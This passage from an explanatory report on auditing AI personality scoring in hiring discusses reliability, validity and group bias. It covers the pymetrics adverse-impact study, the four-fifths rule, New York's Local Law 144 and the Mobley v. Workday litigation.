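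GPT-4 did about as well over a longer gap. When 145 of the mock trainees repeated the interview 7 to 24 months later, its ratings of the two interviews correlated at 0.59 for extraversion and 0.39 for conscientiousness.

Some of this variation comes from the people being interviewed, who practise, have better days and choose different stories to tell. Hickman and colleagues cite a study of 2,060 people in which scores from interviews a year apart correlated at only 0.26 to 0.35. In another study they cite, personality questionnaire scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.83 over six years. Automated scoring therefore seems at least as steady as a human interviewer, but much less steady than an ordinary questionnaire.

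Low repeatability also limits how accurate a score can be. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and the stable quality it measures is the square root of the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.50 can have a correlation of at most about 0.71 with any trait. Even if the score's stable part reflected only cooperativeness, the score would still place a quarter of applicants on the wrong side of the median.

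*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) bases its audit on a common textbook standard that a reliability of 0.80 is enough for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals need at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. None of the interview scores above reaches 0.90 when people repeat the interview. Applied strictly, the standard would rule out human interviews too, which few employers would accept. It would be more practical to stop treating a single interview score as decisive, whether a person or an automated system gave it.

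The employer should ask the vendor for two correlations, one between two scorings of the same recordings and one between scores from recordings of the same people made some weeks apart. Both should be for cooperativeness alone, not an average over several traits, and should come from the version of the software the employer will use. The employer should also ask how many people's scores crossed the cut-off of 50 between the two recordings. A vendor that has never recorded anyone twice doesn't know whether its score reflects a lasting trait or only how someone came across that day.

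### Stability under irrelevant changes

A cooperativeness score shouldn't depend on the file format or on whether the applicant has a cold. Rhea and colleagues tested for this kind of sensitivity in Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that inferred personality from CVs and social media profiles. They used material from 94 people and ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021, so the results are out of date for those products. The method is still a good model for an audit, and the subscriptions cost only about $3,000.

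Both products scored people on DiSC, which has four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. The DiSC website advises against using the scores to screen applicants. Crystal gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.92. Its scores from people's CVs and from their LinkedIn profiles, taken on the same day, correlated at 0.23 to 0.53. Some disagreement is reasonable because a CV and a profile contain different information, but Crystal let employers rank applicants against each other even when it had scored some from CVs and others from LinkedIn.

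Humantic AI's scores changed little when the format of a CV changed, with correlations of 0.98 or more. But when the auditors added the address of a person's LinkedIn profile to an otherwise identical CV, the old and new scores correlated at between 0.08 and 0.69, depending on the trait. The four months between the two sets of scores may explain some of the difference, but the delay is unlikely to be the main cause, because unchanged CVs scored a month apart had correlated at 0.96 or more. When a CV contained the link, the software ignored the CV and took its information from LinkedIn instead. It also stored the email address on the CV, and later gave the same personality score to a blank page containing only that address. In one case it tied a participant's profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

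A reviewer would have struggled to notice any of this, because she would have seen a sensible CV and a plausible score, with no sign that the score came from another document. Only resubmitting files with deliberate changes revealed it.

Irrelevant influences also affect scores from video interviews. All three models that Hickman and colleagues trained on observers' ratings of agreeableness gave higher scores to people with less hoarse voices, so a sore throat would have lowered an applicant's agreeableness score. HireVue's current system avoids this fault by scoring only words, but wording can be an irrelevant influence too. On both platforms that Privacy International tested, generic CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT CVs left out the names of employers and universities.

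The employer in the example could resubmit 50 recordings with one change at a time, such as quieter sound, another file format or a hand-corrected transcript. It should compare the average scores of the original and changed versions, as well as the correlation between them. If poor sound lowered every score by exactly five points, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, but in a real hiring round only the applicants with poor microphones would lose five points.

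The contract should give the employer the right to run such tests, ideally through ordinary accounts. Humantic AI noticed the audit within a week and offered to collaborate, but the auditors declined because they wanted to stay independent. They had no reason to think the company changed its system in response to the audit, though they couldn't rule it out.

### Agreement with other measures

If a score measures agreeableness, it should agree with other credible measures of that trait. These are usually self-reports or trained observers' ratings, and the software can look much more accurate when compared with one than with the other.

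Hickman and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly. They recorded mock interviews with 1,073 people, made up of 324 online workers and two groups of students, of 432 and 317. Each group answered different questions. They then trained 30 models, one for each combination of Big Five trait, group and kind of label. The models could use people's words, the sound of their voices and their facial movements.

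The models trained on observers' ratings agreed with the observers at 0.40 on average when tested on people from the same group who were not in the training data. The models trained on self-reports agreed with the self-reports at only 0.12. For people from the other groups, who had answered different questions, the figures were 0.37 and about 0.08.

If developers must choose between the two, observers' ratings are the better training target. But the observers watched the same recordings that the models analysed, so a model can agree with them by picking up whatever impresses strangers in a short video, whether or not it reflects how the person usually behaves. Self-reports draw on a lifetime of information that isn't in the recording. They have their own distortions, though nobody in this study could gain a job by flattering themselves. The poor result for self-reports therefore counts against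 describing the scores as measures of lasting personality, though it doesn't show that the scores are worthless.

The results for agreeableness, which matter most to an employer interested in cooperativeness, are among the weaker ones. Models trained on observers' ratings reached agreement of 0.41 and 0.44 in two of the groups but only 0.17 in the third, even though the third group's questions were written to draw out each trait, including one about a co-worker who asks for help with a project. When the researchers tested the two better models on new groups with new questions, agreement fell to 0.28 for both. At that level, the model's score and the observers' rating would fall on opposite sides of the median for about 41% of people. Some vendors let employers write their own questions, and for those employers 0.28 is the most relevant figure.

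Agreeableness scores were also inconsistent between models. When two models trained on different groups scored the same students on different days, their agreeableness scores correlated at 0.19 on average, compared with 0.66 for extraversion. An applicant's agreeableness score would therefore depend heavily on which people the developer had recorded to train the model.

Language models, which need no training on interviews, show a similar pattern. In the study by Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, GPT-4 accounted for 53% of the variation in observers' ratings of extraversion, compared with 36% for a smaller model that the researchers had trained on their own data. For observers' ratings of conscientiousness, GPT-4 accounted for only 11%, compared with 23% for the smaller model. GPT-4 accounted for 18% of the variation in self-reported extraversion and none in self-reported conscientiousness.

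In the same study, GPT-4 also rated each person's overall interview performance. These were its most repeatable ratings, at 0.83 for the same transcript and 0.85 across two interviews, but they predicted professional recruiters' ratings worse than giving everyone the average would have. That could happen just because GPT-4 was too generous to everybody, so the study also included a hiring simulation. With fewer than ten places to fill, the recruiters would have chosen under 10% of the people GPT-4 chose. The recruiters didn't agree closely among themselves, so their ratings are an imperfect standard, but a vendor that advertised only the 0.85 would still be giving a very misleading picture.

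Inferring personality from written text is no easier. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four small open models judge from student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts whether the writer had each of the Big Five traits. For each of 135 combinations of model, trait, dataset and instructions, they calculated one F1 score for people with the trait and another for people without it. F1 combines how often a model is right when it assigns someone to a group with how many of that group's members it finds. Only 13 combinations reached 0.5 on both scores, which is about what tossing a coin would score if half the people had the trait. Longer instructions with descriptions of the trait made the models answer "present" more often, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. The open models were much smaller than any a serious vendor would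 need to rely on now, so the study is better evidence against careless use than against the best current systems.

Di Cursi and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and a smaller version of it judged the personalities of 102 people from 15-minute interviews. Agreement with a short personality questionnaire was mostly zero, and reached 0.25 only for agreeableness. The two models agreed with each other at 0.50 or more. An employer that checks one AI system against another may therefore miss mistakes that both systems make.

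*Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, a University of Tartu study, reports a more hopeful result. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each participant and then estimated their Big Five traits. The estimates correlated with scores from a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 for agreeableness and up to 0.58 for extraversion. It is plausible that conversations work better than recordings, because the model can follow up on vague answers. But only 33 people took part, so the correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

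The Tartu researchers also call the two methods "statistically equivalent" for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism because the average scores didn't differ significantly, but that doesn't show they are equivalent. A small study often fails to detect a real difference, and two methods can have the same average while disagreeing about nearly everyone. Participants rated both the AI's and the questionnaire's profiles about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but they could have given the same rating to a description vague enough to fit most people.

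A large study in a neighbouring field also found fairly close agreement with human raters. In *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026), Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker tested a system that scores written answers to simulated business problems for 38 competencies, such as strategic thinking. These are work skills rather than personality traits. According to Dolan (2026), in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*, the researchers built the system from the answers of 15,411 applicants for leadership roles, then compared it with three experienced assessors on 1,168 new applicants. The overall correlation was 0.63. Bronkhorst works for an assessment firm, so an independent replication would be useful.

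In the leadership study, when the system flagged a passage as showing a competency, it was right about 92% of the time. But the correlation between final scores was 0.63, which means about 28% of people would fall above the median on one score and below it on the other. A vendor that called the system "92% accurate" at assessing applicants would be wrong, because that figure applies only to the flagged passages.

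None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026), which appeared in August and used recordings of 363 people in online group discussions, still describes its results as "initial psychometric benchmarks". Newer models are far more capable in general and may well judge transcripts better, but they can't recover information that the applicant never gave. A vendor that has switched to a newer model needs new results, because the old ones came from different software.

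Overseers should ask a vendor how strongly its cooperativeness score correlates with at least two other measures, tested on people and questions not used in training. One of the measures should come from outside the interview, such as ratings by people who have worked with the applicant. A vendor can fail this check by reporting a low correlation, but it often fails by giving a percentage with no explanation. Humantic AI advertised accuracy of "80-100%" and Crystal 80%, and Rhea and colleagues could find almost nothing about how either company arrived at its figure.

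### Separation from other traits

A cooperativeness score may agree with other measures of cooperativeness only because they all pick up general likeability. Ruling this out requires showing that the score agrees more closely with measures of cooperativeness than with measures of other traits.

In the third group studied by Hickman and colleagues, the models' scores did not separate the traits. Scores from models trained on observers' ratings correlated with those ratings of the same trait at 0.38 on average, but scores for two different traits correlated with each other just as strongly, at about 0.38. The models trained on the first group did better, with correlations of about 0.41 with the observers' ratings and 0.24 between traits. The overlap between traits comes partly from the human ratings used as labels, which tend to reflect one overall impression.

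In the Tartu study, the AI's conscientiousness scores grouped more closely with extraversion than with the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores. With 33 people, this could be chance, but the mistake is plausible because someone who talks energetically about getting things done can easily sound conscientious.

The score may also reflect how much a person talks. Speaking more words raised the scores for both extraversion and conscientiousness in all three of the relevant models that Hickman and colleagues built. The employer can check this without the vendor's help by counting the words in each of its 2,400 transcripts and correlating the counts with the cooperativeness scores. If the correlation is high, say 0.6, the employer may be rejecting people mainly for saying little.

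A vendor should also be able to supply the full table of correlations between its trait scores and independent measures of every trait. If its cooperativeness score correlates at 0.35 with a questionnaire on agreeableness but at 0.45 with one on extraversion, the vendor has mislabeled the score.

### Faces and expressions

Software that reads faces has to pass the same checks, and there are particular reasons to doubt that it will.

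In the study by Hickman and colleagues, the agreeableness models relied little on faces. Words accounted for 87% of the weight, and voice and face together accounted for 13%. Facial and head movements accounted for 9% in the conscientiousness models. They mattered much only in the extraversion models, where they accounted for 28% and variation in smiling was one of the consistent signals. These percentages describe what the models relied on, not how much accuracy would be lost without the video, but they fit with HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis because it added so little.

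Some products first convert an expression into an emotion, such as fear, and then treat the emotion as evidence about personality. Both steps can fail. Hickman and colleagues avoided emotion labels because expressions depend heavily on context, citing a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues. A stressed candidate may look calm because looking calm helps in an interview. Even if the software correctly detected fear, fear in an interview is a temporary state rather than a personality trait.

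Impressive results for video can also be misleading. Hickman and colleagues list a 2016 study by Ponce-López and colleagues that used 10,000 15-second YouTube clips. Its models accounted for 54% of the variation in viewers' ratings of conscientiousness, more than for any other trait. Fifteen seconds of video seems unlikely to reveal whether someone meets deadlines. Viewers probably form similar first impressions, which the models learned to predict.

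Looks probably influence those impressions. In the mock traineeship data, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues had raters judge attractiveness from a few seconds of video. These judgments correlated at 0.25 with observers' ratings of extraversion but only 0.12 with people's ratings of themselves. A model trained to predict observers' ratings from faces could therefore measure attractiveness and report it as extraversion.

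A vendor can't validate a face-based score just by showing that it predicts salary or promotion. If employers favour attractive people, a score that measured only attractiveness would predict both. The employer should ask the vendor for results with the picture removed. If accuracy hardly changes, there is no measurement reason to analyse faces.

### Prediction of later behaviour

The invented employer wants people who will cooperate at work, so a good test would compare applicants' scores with a later outcome, such as colleagues' ratings of how much each new employee helped in the first six months.

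Few studies test whether software's personality scores predict outcomes such as grades. As a first step, Hickman and colleagues compared the scores with students' self-reported grades and test results. Together, the five scores from models trained on observers' ratings accounted for about 6% of the variation in school grades among the 375 students who reported them. They didn't significantly predict university grades in the same group. Higher agreeableness scores were associated with somewhat lower mathematics results, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.24 for two models. Students who described themselves as agreeable showed the same pattern, so it probably isn't an artifact of the software. An employer that selects strongly for agreeableness may therefore select against other qualities it wants, such as mathematical ability.

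The field experiment by Avery and colleagues was closer to a real work setting, but the researchers recorded only whether applicants found new jobs, not how well they cooperated in them. Even good personality tests have a mixed record. Rhea and colleagues quote a 2007 paper in which Morgeson and colleagues called the tests' power to predict job performance "often disappointingly low". So a score could measure agreeableness fairly well and still be of little use for choosing staff.

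If an employer hires only applicants with high scores, it never finds out how the others would have behaved, so a study of its hires can understate how well the score predicts behavior. Suppose scores and later cooperation correlate at 0.30 among all 2,400 applicants. Among the 58% who advance, the correlation drops to about 0.20 because their scores are more alike. Vendors can legitimately correct for this, but they should report the figure before and after the correction, since a large correction rests on assumptions about how people nobody observed would have behaved.

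A silent trial keeps the scores from influencing the ratings used to check them. For one hiring round, the software scores every applicant, but nobody sees the results and the employer hires as it did before. Six months later, the employer compares the new employees' scores with ratings from colleagues who still haven't seen the scores. A manager who knows that a new employee scored high may notice more of that person's helpful acts.

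The trial has to be fairly large. With 100 new employees, an observed correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.47. With 400, the range narrows to about 0.21 to 0.39. Few employers hire that many people into one kind of job, so an employer may have to pool its results with others or rely on a vendor's study of very similar jobs. A vendor that can offer only testimonials, or evidence that its clients hire faster, hasn't shown that the score predicts anything about applicants.

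### Useful on average, wrong about many people

Suppose the invented employer's score correlates at 0.30 with true cooperativeness, which seems a fair guess given the results for agreeableness. The real correlation could be somewhat higher, because the measures researchers compare scores with also contain errors, or lower, because software and observers may share the same mistaken impressions.

A cut-off at the median would misclassify about 967 of the 2,400 applicants, rejecting about 480 who are more cooperative than the median and passing about as many who are less cooperative. The employer's actual cut-off rejects 42% of applicants, or 1,008 people, and about 470 of them belong among the more cooperative 58%.

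The employer would still do better using the score than choosing at random. Rejecting 1,008 people by lottery would turn away about 585 of the more cooperative group, so the score prevents around 115 such mistakes. If true cooperativeness had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the people who advance would average 52. If only the top-scoring tenth advanced, their average would be about 55. Small gains like these can be worthwhile for a company that hires thousands of people, especially when scoring costs next to nothing. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its product improves hiring even though a large share of the individual judgements are wrong.

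The employer gains from using the scores across many decisions, where the errors partly cancel out, but each applicant gets only one score and one decision letter, so nothing offsets an error in that score.

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a cut-off of 50 that rejects 42% of applicants implies an average of about 52. The applicant who scored 46 is therefore 0.6 standard deviations below the average score. With a correlation of 0.30, the best estimate of her true cooperativeness is only 0.18 standard deviations below average, with nearly as much uncertainty as before she was scored. The employer rejects her even though her chance of belonging to the more cooperative group has fallen only from 58% before the interview to about 51% after it.

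## Testing whether errors fall on particular groups

With a correlation of 0.30, the hypothetical employer turns away about 470 people who belong among its more cooperative applicants. These mistakes may be spread evenly across all applicants, or fall mostly on people with strong accents or a stammer. The overall correlation could be 0.30 in either case, so the employer has to calculate its results separately for each group to find out.

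People who design psychological tests use "bias" in a narrow sense. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) defines it as systematic error that affects different groups differently. A gap between two groups' average scores doesn't prove bias, because the groups may really differ. For example, an accurate measure of height will show that men are taller than women on average.

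### How group bias enters a score

Biased labels are probably the most serious source of such errors, because the model learns to reproduce them. If raters hear the same firm answer as decisive from a man and abrasive from a woman, the model will learn to mark women down for firmness. Booth and colleagues cite a 2016 study of mock interviews by Muralidhar and colleagues, in which automated scores for professional and social skills were often much higher for men than for women. Muralidhar's team suspected that the human ratings behind the scores contained gender stereotypes. Checking such a model against the same ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, since the model's scores would match them.

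People from different cultures may also show the same trait in different ways. Suppose an applicant grew up where talking about one's own good deeds is bad manners. When asked about a time she helped a colleague, she describes what the team achieved and leaves out her own part. A model that relies on talk about helping others will underrate her, and it can't learn to do better if its training data included few people like her.

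Speech recognition adds errors before scoring begins. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from five large technology companies on interviews with Black and white Americans, and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but differences remain in more recent figures. *Algorithm-Facilitated Discrimination* (Sheard, 2025) cites a hiring vendor whose error rate was below 10% for English speakers in the United States and 12% to 22% for non-native speakers. At 22%, a 300-word answer would contain about 66 errors. These errors may raise some speakers' scores and lower others', which could leave the group's average unchanged but make its scores less accurate.

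Disabilities can change the signals that software reads. An autistic applicant may look away from the camera, a stammer lengthens pauses, and a hand tremor slows someone down in a timed game. The tools can also work less well for some people. Booth and colleagues note that eye trackers have trouble with corrective lenses and that software for reading facial expressions is less accurate for people with darker skin.

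Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs doesn't stop errors from falling on particular groups, because other inputs carry the same information. The pitch of a voice is strongly related to the speaker's sex, and a gap in a CV may reflect an illness.

### Unequal selection and unequal accuracy

An employer can compare how often each group advances, or how accurately the score measures the trait within each group. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

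Comparing selection rates does not show whether errors fall more heavily on one group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are cooperative enough for a job, a perfect score that advances exactly those people makes no mistakes, yet it advances the second group at only two-thirds the rate of the first. If an employer instead advances the top-scoring half of its native English speakers and the top-scoring half of its non-native speakers, the selection rates are identical, but the errors may not be. With a correlation between score and cooperativeness of 0.40 for native speakers and 0.10 for non-native speakers, the score puts about 37% of native speakers on the wrong side of their group's median and 47% of non-native speakers, close to the 50% expected from chance.

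Selection rates are much easier to compare than accuracy, because the employer needs to know only who advanced and which group each applicant belongs to. A large gap in selection rates is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether a cooperativeness score is wrong about anyone. Comparing the score's accuracy across groups tests this more directly, but it requires an independent measure of cooperativeness for people in each group. If that measure is biased, the comparison may miss bias in the score or find bias that isn't there.

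### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The usual test of selection rates comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It starts with the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. Small numbers can produce a low ratio by luck, so analysts often add a two-proportion z-test:

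z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups were equally likely to be selected. When z is 1.96 or more, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, at most about 5% of the time.

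Suppose the invented employer advances 840 of 1,400 white applicants (60%) and 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is about 4.0, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. If the employer had a tenth as many applicants and advanced 84 of 140 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would fall to about 1.3. The employer then couldn't rule out chance, but it also wouldn't have shown that its score treats the groups equally.

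The ratio also depends on where the employer puts the cut-off. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, and one group averages two points lower. The impact ratio is 0.84 if half the higher-scoring group advances, but 0.69 if only a tenth of that group does. Because the same scores can produce either ratio, a vendor's assurance that its product passes the four-fifths rule means little unless the vendor tested the employer's own cut-off.

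Combining different jobs can hide adverse impact altogether. In this invented example, 500 Black and 500 white applicants apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 66% | 56% | 1.18 | 3.2 |
| Second job | 40% | 56% | 0.71 | 5.1 |
| Both together | 53% | 56% | 0.95 | 1.3 |

The second job clearly fails the test. The two jobs combined pass on both the ratio and the z-test, because the first job's preference for Black applicants cancels most of the shortfall in the second. The combined result therefore hides the disadvantage to Black applicants who applied only for the second job.

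### The pymetrics study

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure qualities such as trust, altruism, willingness to take risks and planning ability. The data cover roughly 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

When the researchers combined data from all the positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similarly reassuring result, also from combined data.

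Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, leaving 772 for the test of Black applicants' results. Of these, 136 had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. Because some false alarms are expected across 772 tests, the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. After the correction, 82 positions, or 10.62% of those tested, still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. For Asian applicants the share was 5.32%. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men.

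The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the software had recommended people in the disadvantaged group at the same rate as the most-recommended group in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. These gaps appeared even though Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it and the games contained no names or other obvious clues to race.

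The researchers also looked at people who applied for several positions. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently turned down the average 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% for four applications and roughly one in 6,000 for ten. The 4% is less certain than it looks, because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them is about 21 people.

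One reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application made in that time. The researchers also found 42 models that more than one employer used. To test whether some people had no chance anywhere, they had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so anyone in the sample would have been recommended somewhere if they had applied widely enough.

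Bommasani and colleagues blame at least part of this clustering on employers' reliance on a single vendor. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were no more common than chance would predict. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the invented applications were meant to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Good judges working independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates.

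The study did not test validity, so it can't show whether the people the software turned down would have done the jobs badly, or whether another method would have chosen equally good staff with smaller gaps between groups. The researchers also saw recommendations rather than final hires. About 60% of applicants gave no race, so the researchers expect they undercounted the harm. This seems right for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

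The research team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), goes further than the paper by concluding that these tools "increase racial bias". The study didn't measure what human recruiters would have done with the same applicants. It does show that a vendor's average across many clients can look reassuring even when there is serious adverse impact at one of them. The invented employer should therefore ask for results from its own jobs.

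### When a model exaggerates a gap

A model can also widen a difference between groups that was small in the human ratings it learned from. Booth and colleagues tested this with recorded mock interviews from 511 students. At least three trained raters scored each student, and a model then learned to predict the ratings from words, voice and movement. The researchers did not include gender in the model's inputs.

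In the table, accuracy is the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings. The gap is women's average minus men's, in standard deviations, so a negative gap means men's average was higher.

| Quality | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Gap in human ratings | Gap in model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
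| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Emotional stability | 0.28 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −0.66 |
| Hireability | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The model predicted hireability equally accurately for women and men, but it more than tripled the gap between their scores. This may be partly because its predictions stayed between about 3 and 6, while the human ratings ran from 1 to 7. When scores bunch together, a small difference between two groups becomes large compared with the differences within each group.

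This matters most when an employer takes only the best-scoring people. Choosing the top tenth by the human ratings of hireability would select women and men at the same rate, but choosing by the model's scores would select 11% of women and 8% of men, an impact ratio of about 0.7. Booth and colleagues write that this would be considered initial evidence of discrimination in the United States. But the 8% is only about 15 men, and the z-statistic is roughly 1.1, so the difference in selection could easily be due to chance. The widening of the average gaps is stronger evidence, because it is calculated from everyone's scores and appears in all five rows of the table.

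The model's accuracy on agreeableness was similar for women and men because it was close to zero for both. An auditor who compared only the difference between the two groups would find little wrong, even though the score was useless. Audits of cooperativeness scores could miss the same problem.

### Disability, deafness and accent

Selection-rate tests work badly for disability. Many applicants don't disclose a disability, and the disabilities that are disclosed vary widely. A game that is easy for a deaf applicant may be impossible for a blind one, and an average over both groups would hide this. An employer with 2,400 applicants may have only three who are deaf, which is too few for a z-test to detect a problem.

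In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts tests that screen out an individual with a disability, or tend to screen out disabled people as a group, unless the employer can show that the test is job-related and necessary. A single applicant can therefore have a claim without group statistics.

In May 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, a consulting firm that sells hiring tests, for marketing them as free of bias. The ACLU argued that one test, which scores people on traits such as positivity and liveliness, uses questions that come close to asking about autism, depression and anxiety. If so, the fault would be in the choice of trait rather than in the measurement, because a test could measure liveliness perfectly and still exclude depressed people from jobs that don't require it. Aon said that its assessments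 follow legal and professional guidelines.

In March 2025, the ACLU and its Colorado branch filed a complaint against Intuit and HireVue on behalf of an Indigenous deaf woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning for a recorded HireVue interview, Intuit refused, and the feedback after her rejection advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit hadn't used its AI assessment in that interview. If so, the complaint provides no evidence about automated scores, but it still describes an interview that disadvantaged a deaf applicant before any person or system scored her answers.

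Neither complaint shows how often such problems occur. The transcription figures are better evidence of a widespread problem, but they concern words rather than trait scores. An employer can check whether transcription errors affect some groups' scores more than others by resubmitting recordings with hand-corrected transcripts and comparing how each group's scores change. If correction raises non-native speakers' cooperativeness scores by four points on average and leaves native speakers' scores unchanged, transcription errors were lowering the first group's scores by that amount, whatever the true level of cooperativeness in either group. This is one of the few bias tests that don't require a separate measure of the trait.

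### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to have a tool audited for bias if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The summary gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women.

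The audit doesn't have to consider age or disability, or whether the tool measures anything, and the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. In the earlier example of a two-point gap, an employer that advances only the top tenth could publish a ratio near 0.84 when the ratio at its own cutoff is closer to 0.69. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to let vendors merge data from many employers and positions, which is what made the pymetrics results look harmless.

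Many employers may not be following the law. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, and outsiders can't easily check. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but they won't deter employers if nobody looks for violations. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

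### *Mobley v. Workday* and federal enforcement

*Mobley v. Workday* is a major American lawsuit about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and says every application failed. He sued in February 2023. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that nobody read the applications (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

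The disputed Workday tools mostly compare CVs with job requirements and don't score personality. The case still matters for trait scores because it tests whether a software vendor can be liable for its clients' hiring. It rests on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even unintended ones. The judge, Rita Lin, has rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate.

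In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. In March 2026, as HR Dive reported, she held that federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate-impact claims. In June she let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California law and a claim that the software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the procedure for adding it. Workday denies all the claims and says its software considers only qualifications.

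No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants, and Workday filed its response on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

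Workday's point about missing ages may be a fair objection to the plaintiffs' evidence, but the missing ages are also a reason for concern about the software. If a system doesn't record who is over 40, nobody can use its records to show that it treats older applicants fairly. An employer that collects no information about groups avoids producing statistics that could embarrass it, but it also has none to offer in its defense if someone sues.

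The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has stopped investigating disparate-impact claims. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027.

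The opinion would also make such claims much harder to win. According to extracts on the law blog Religion Clause (2026), it presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. A cooperativeness score would probably benefit from this presumption, since almost any employer can explain why it wants cooperative staff. Wanting cooperative staff is no evidence that the score identifies them, but the presumption would spare employers the most important validity checks.

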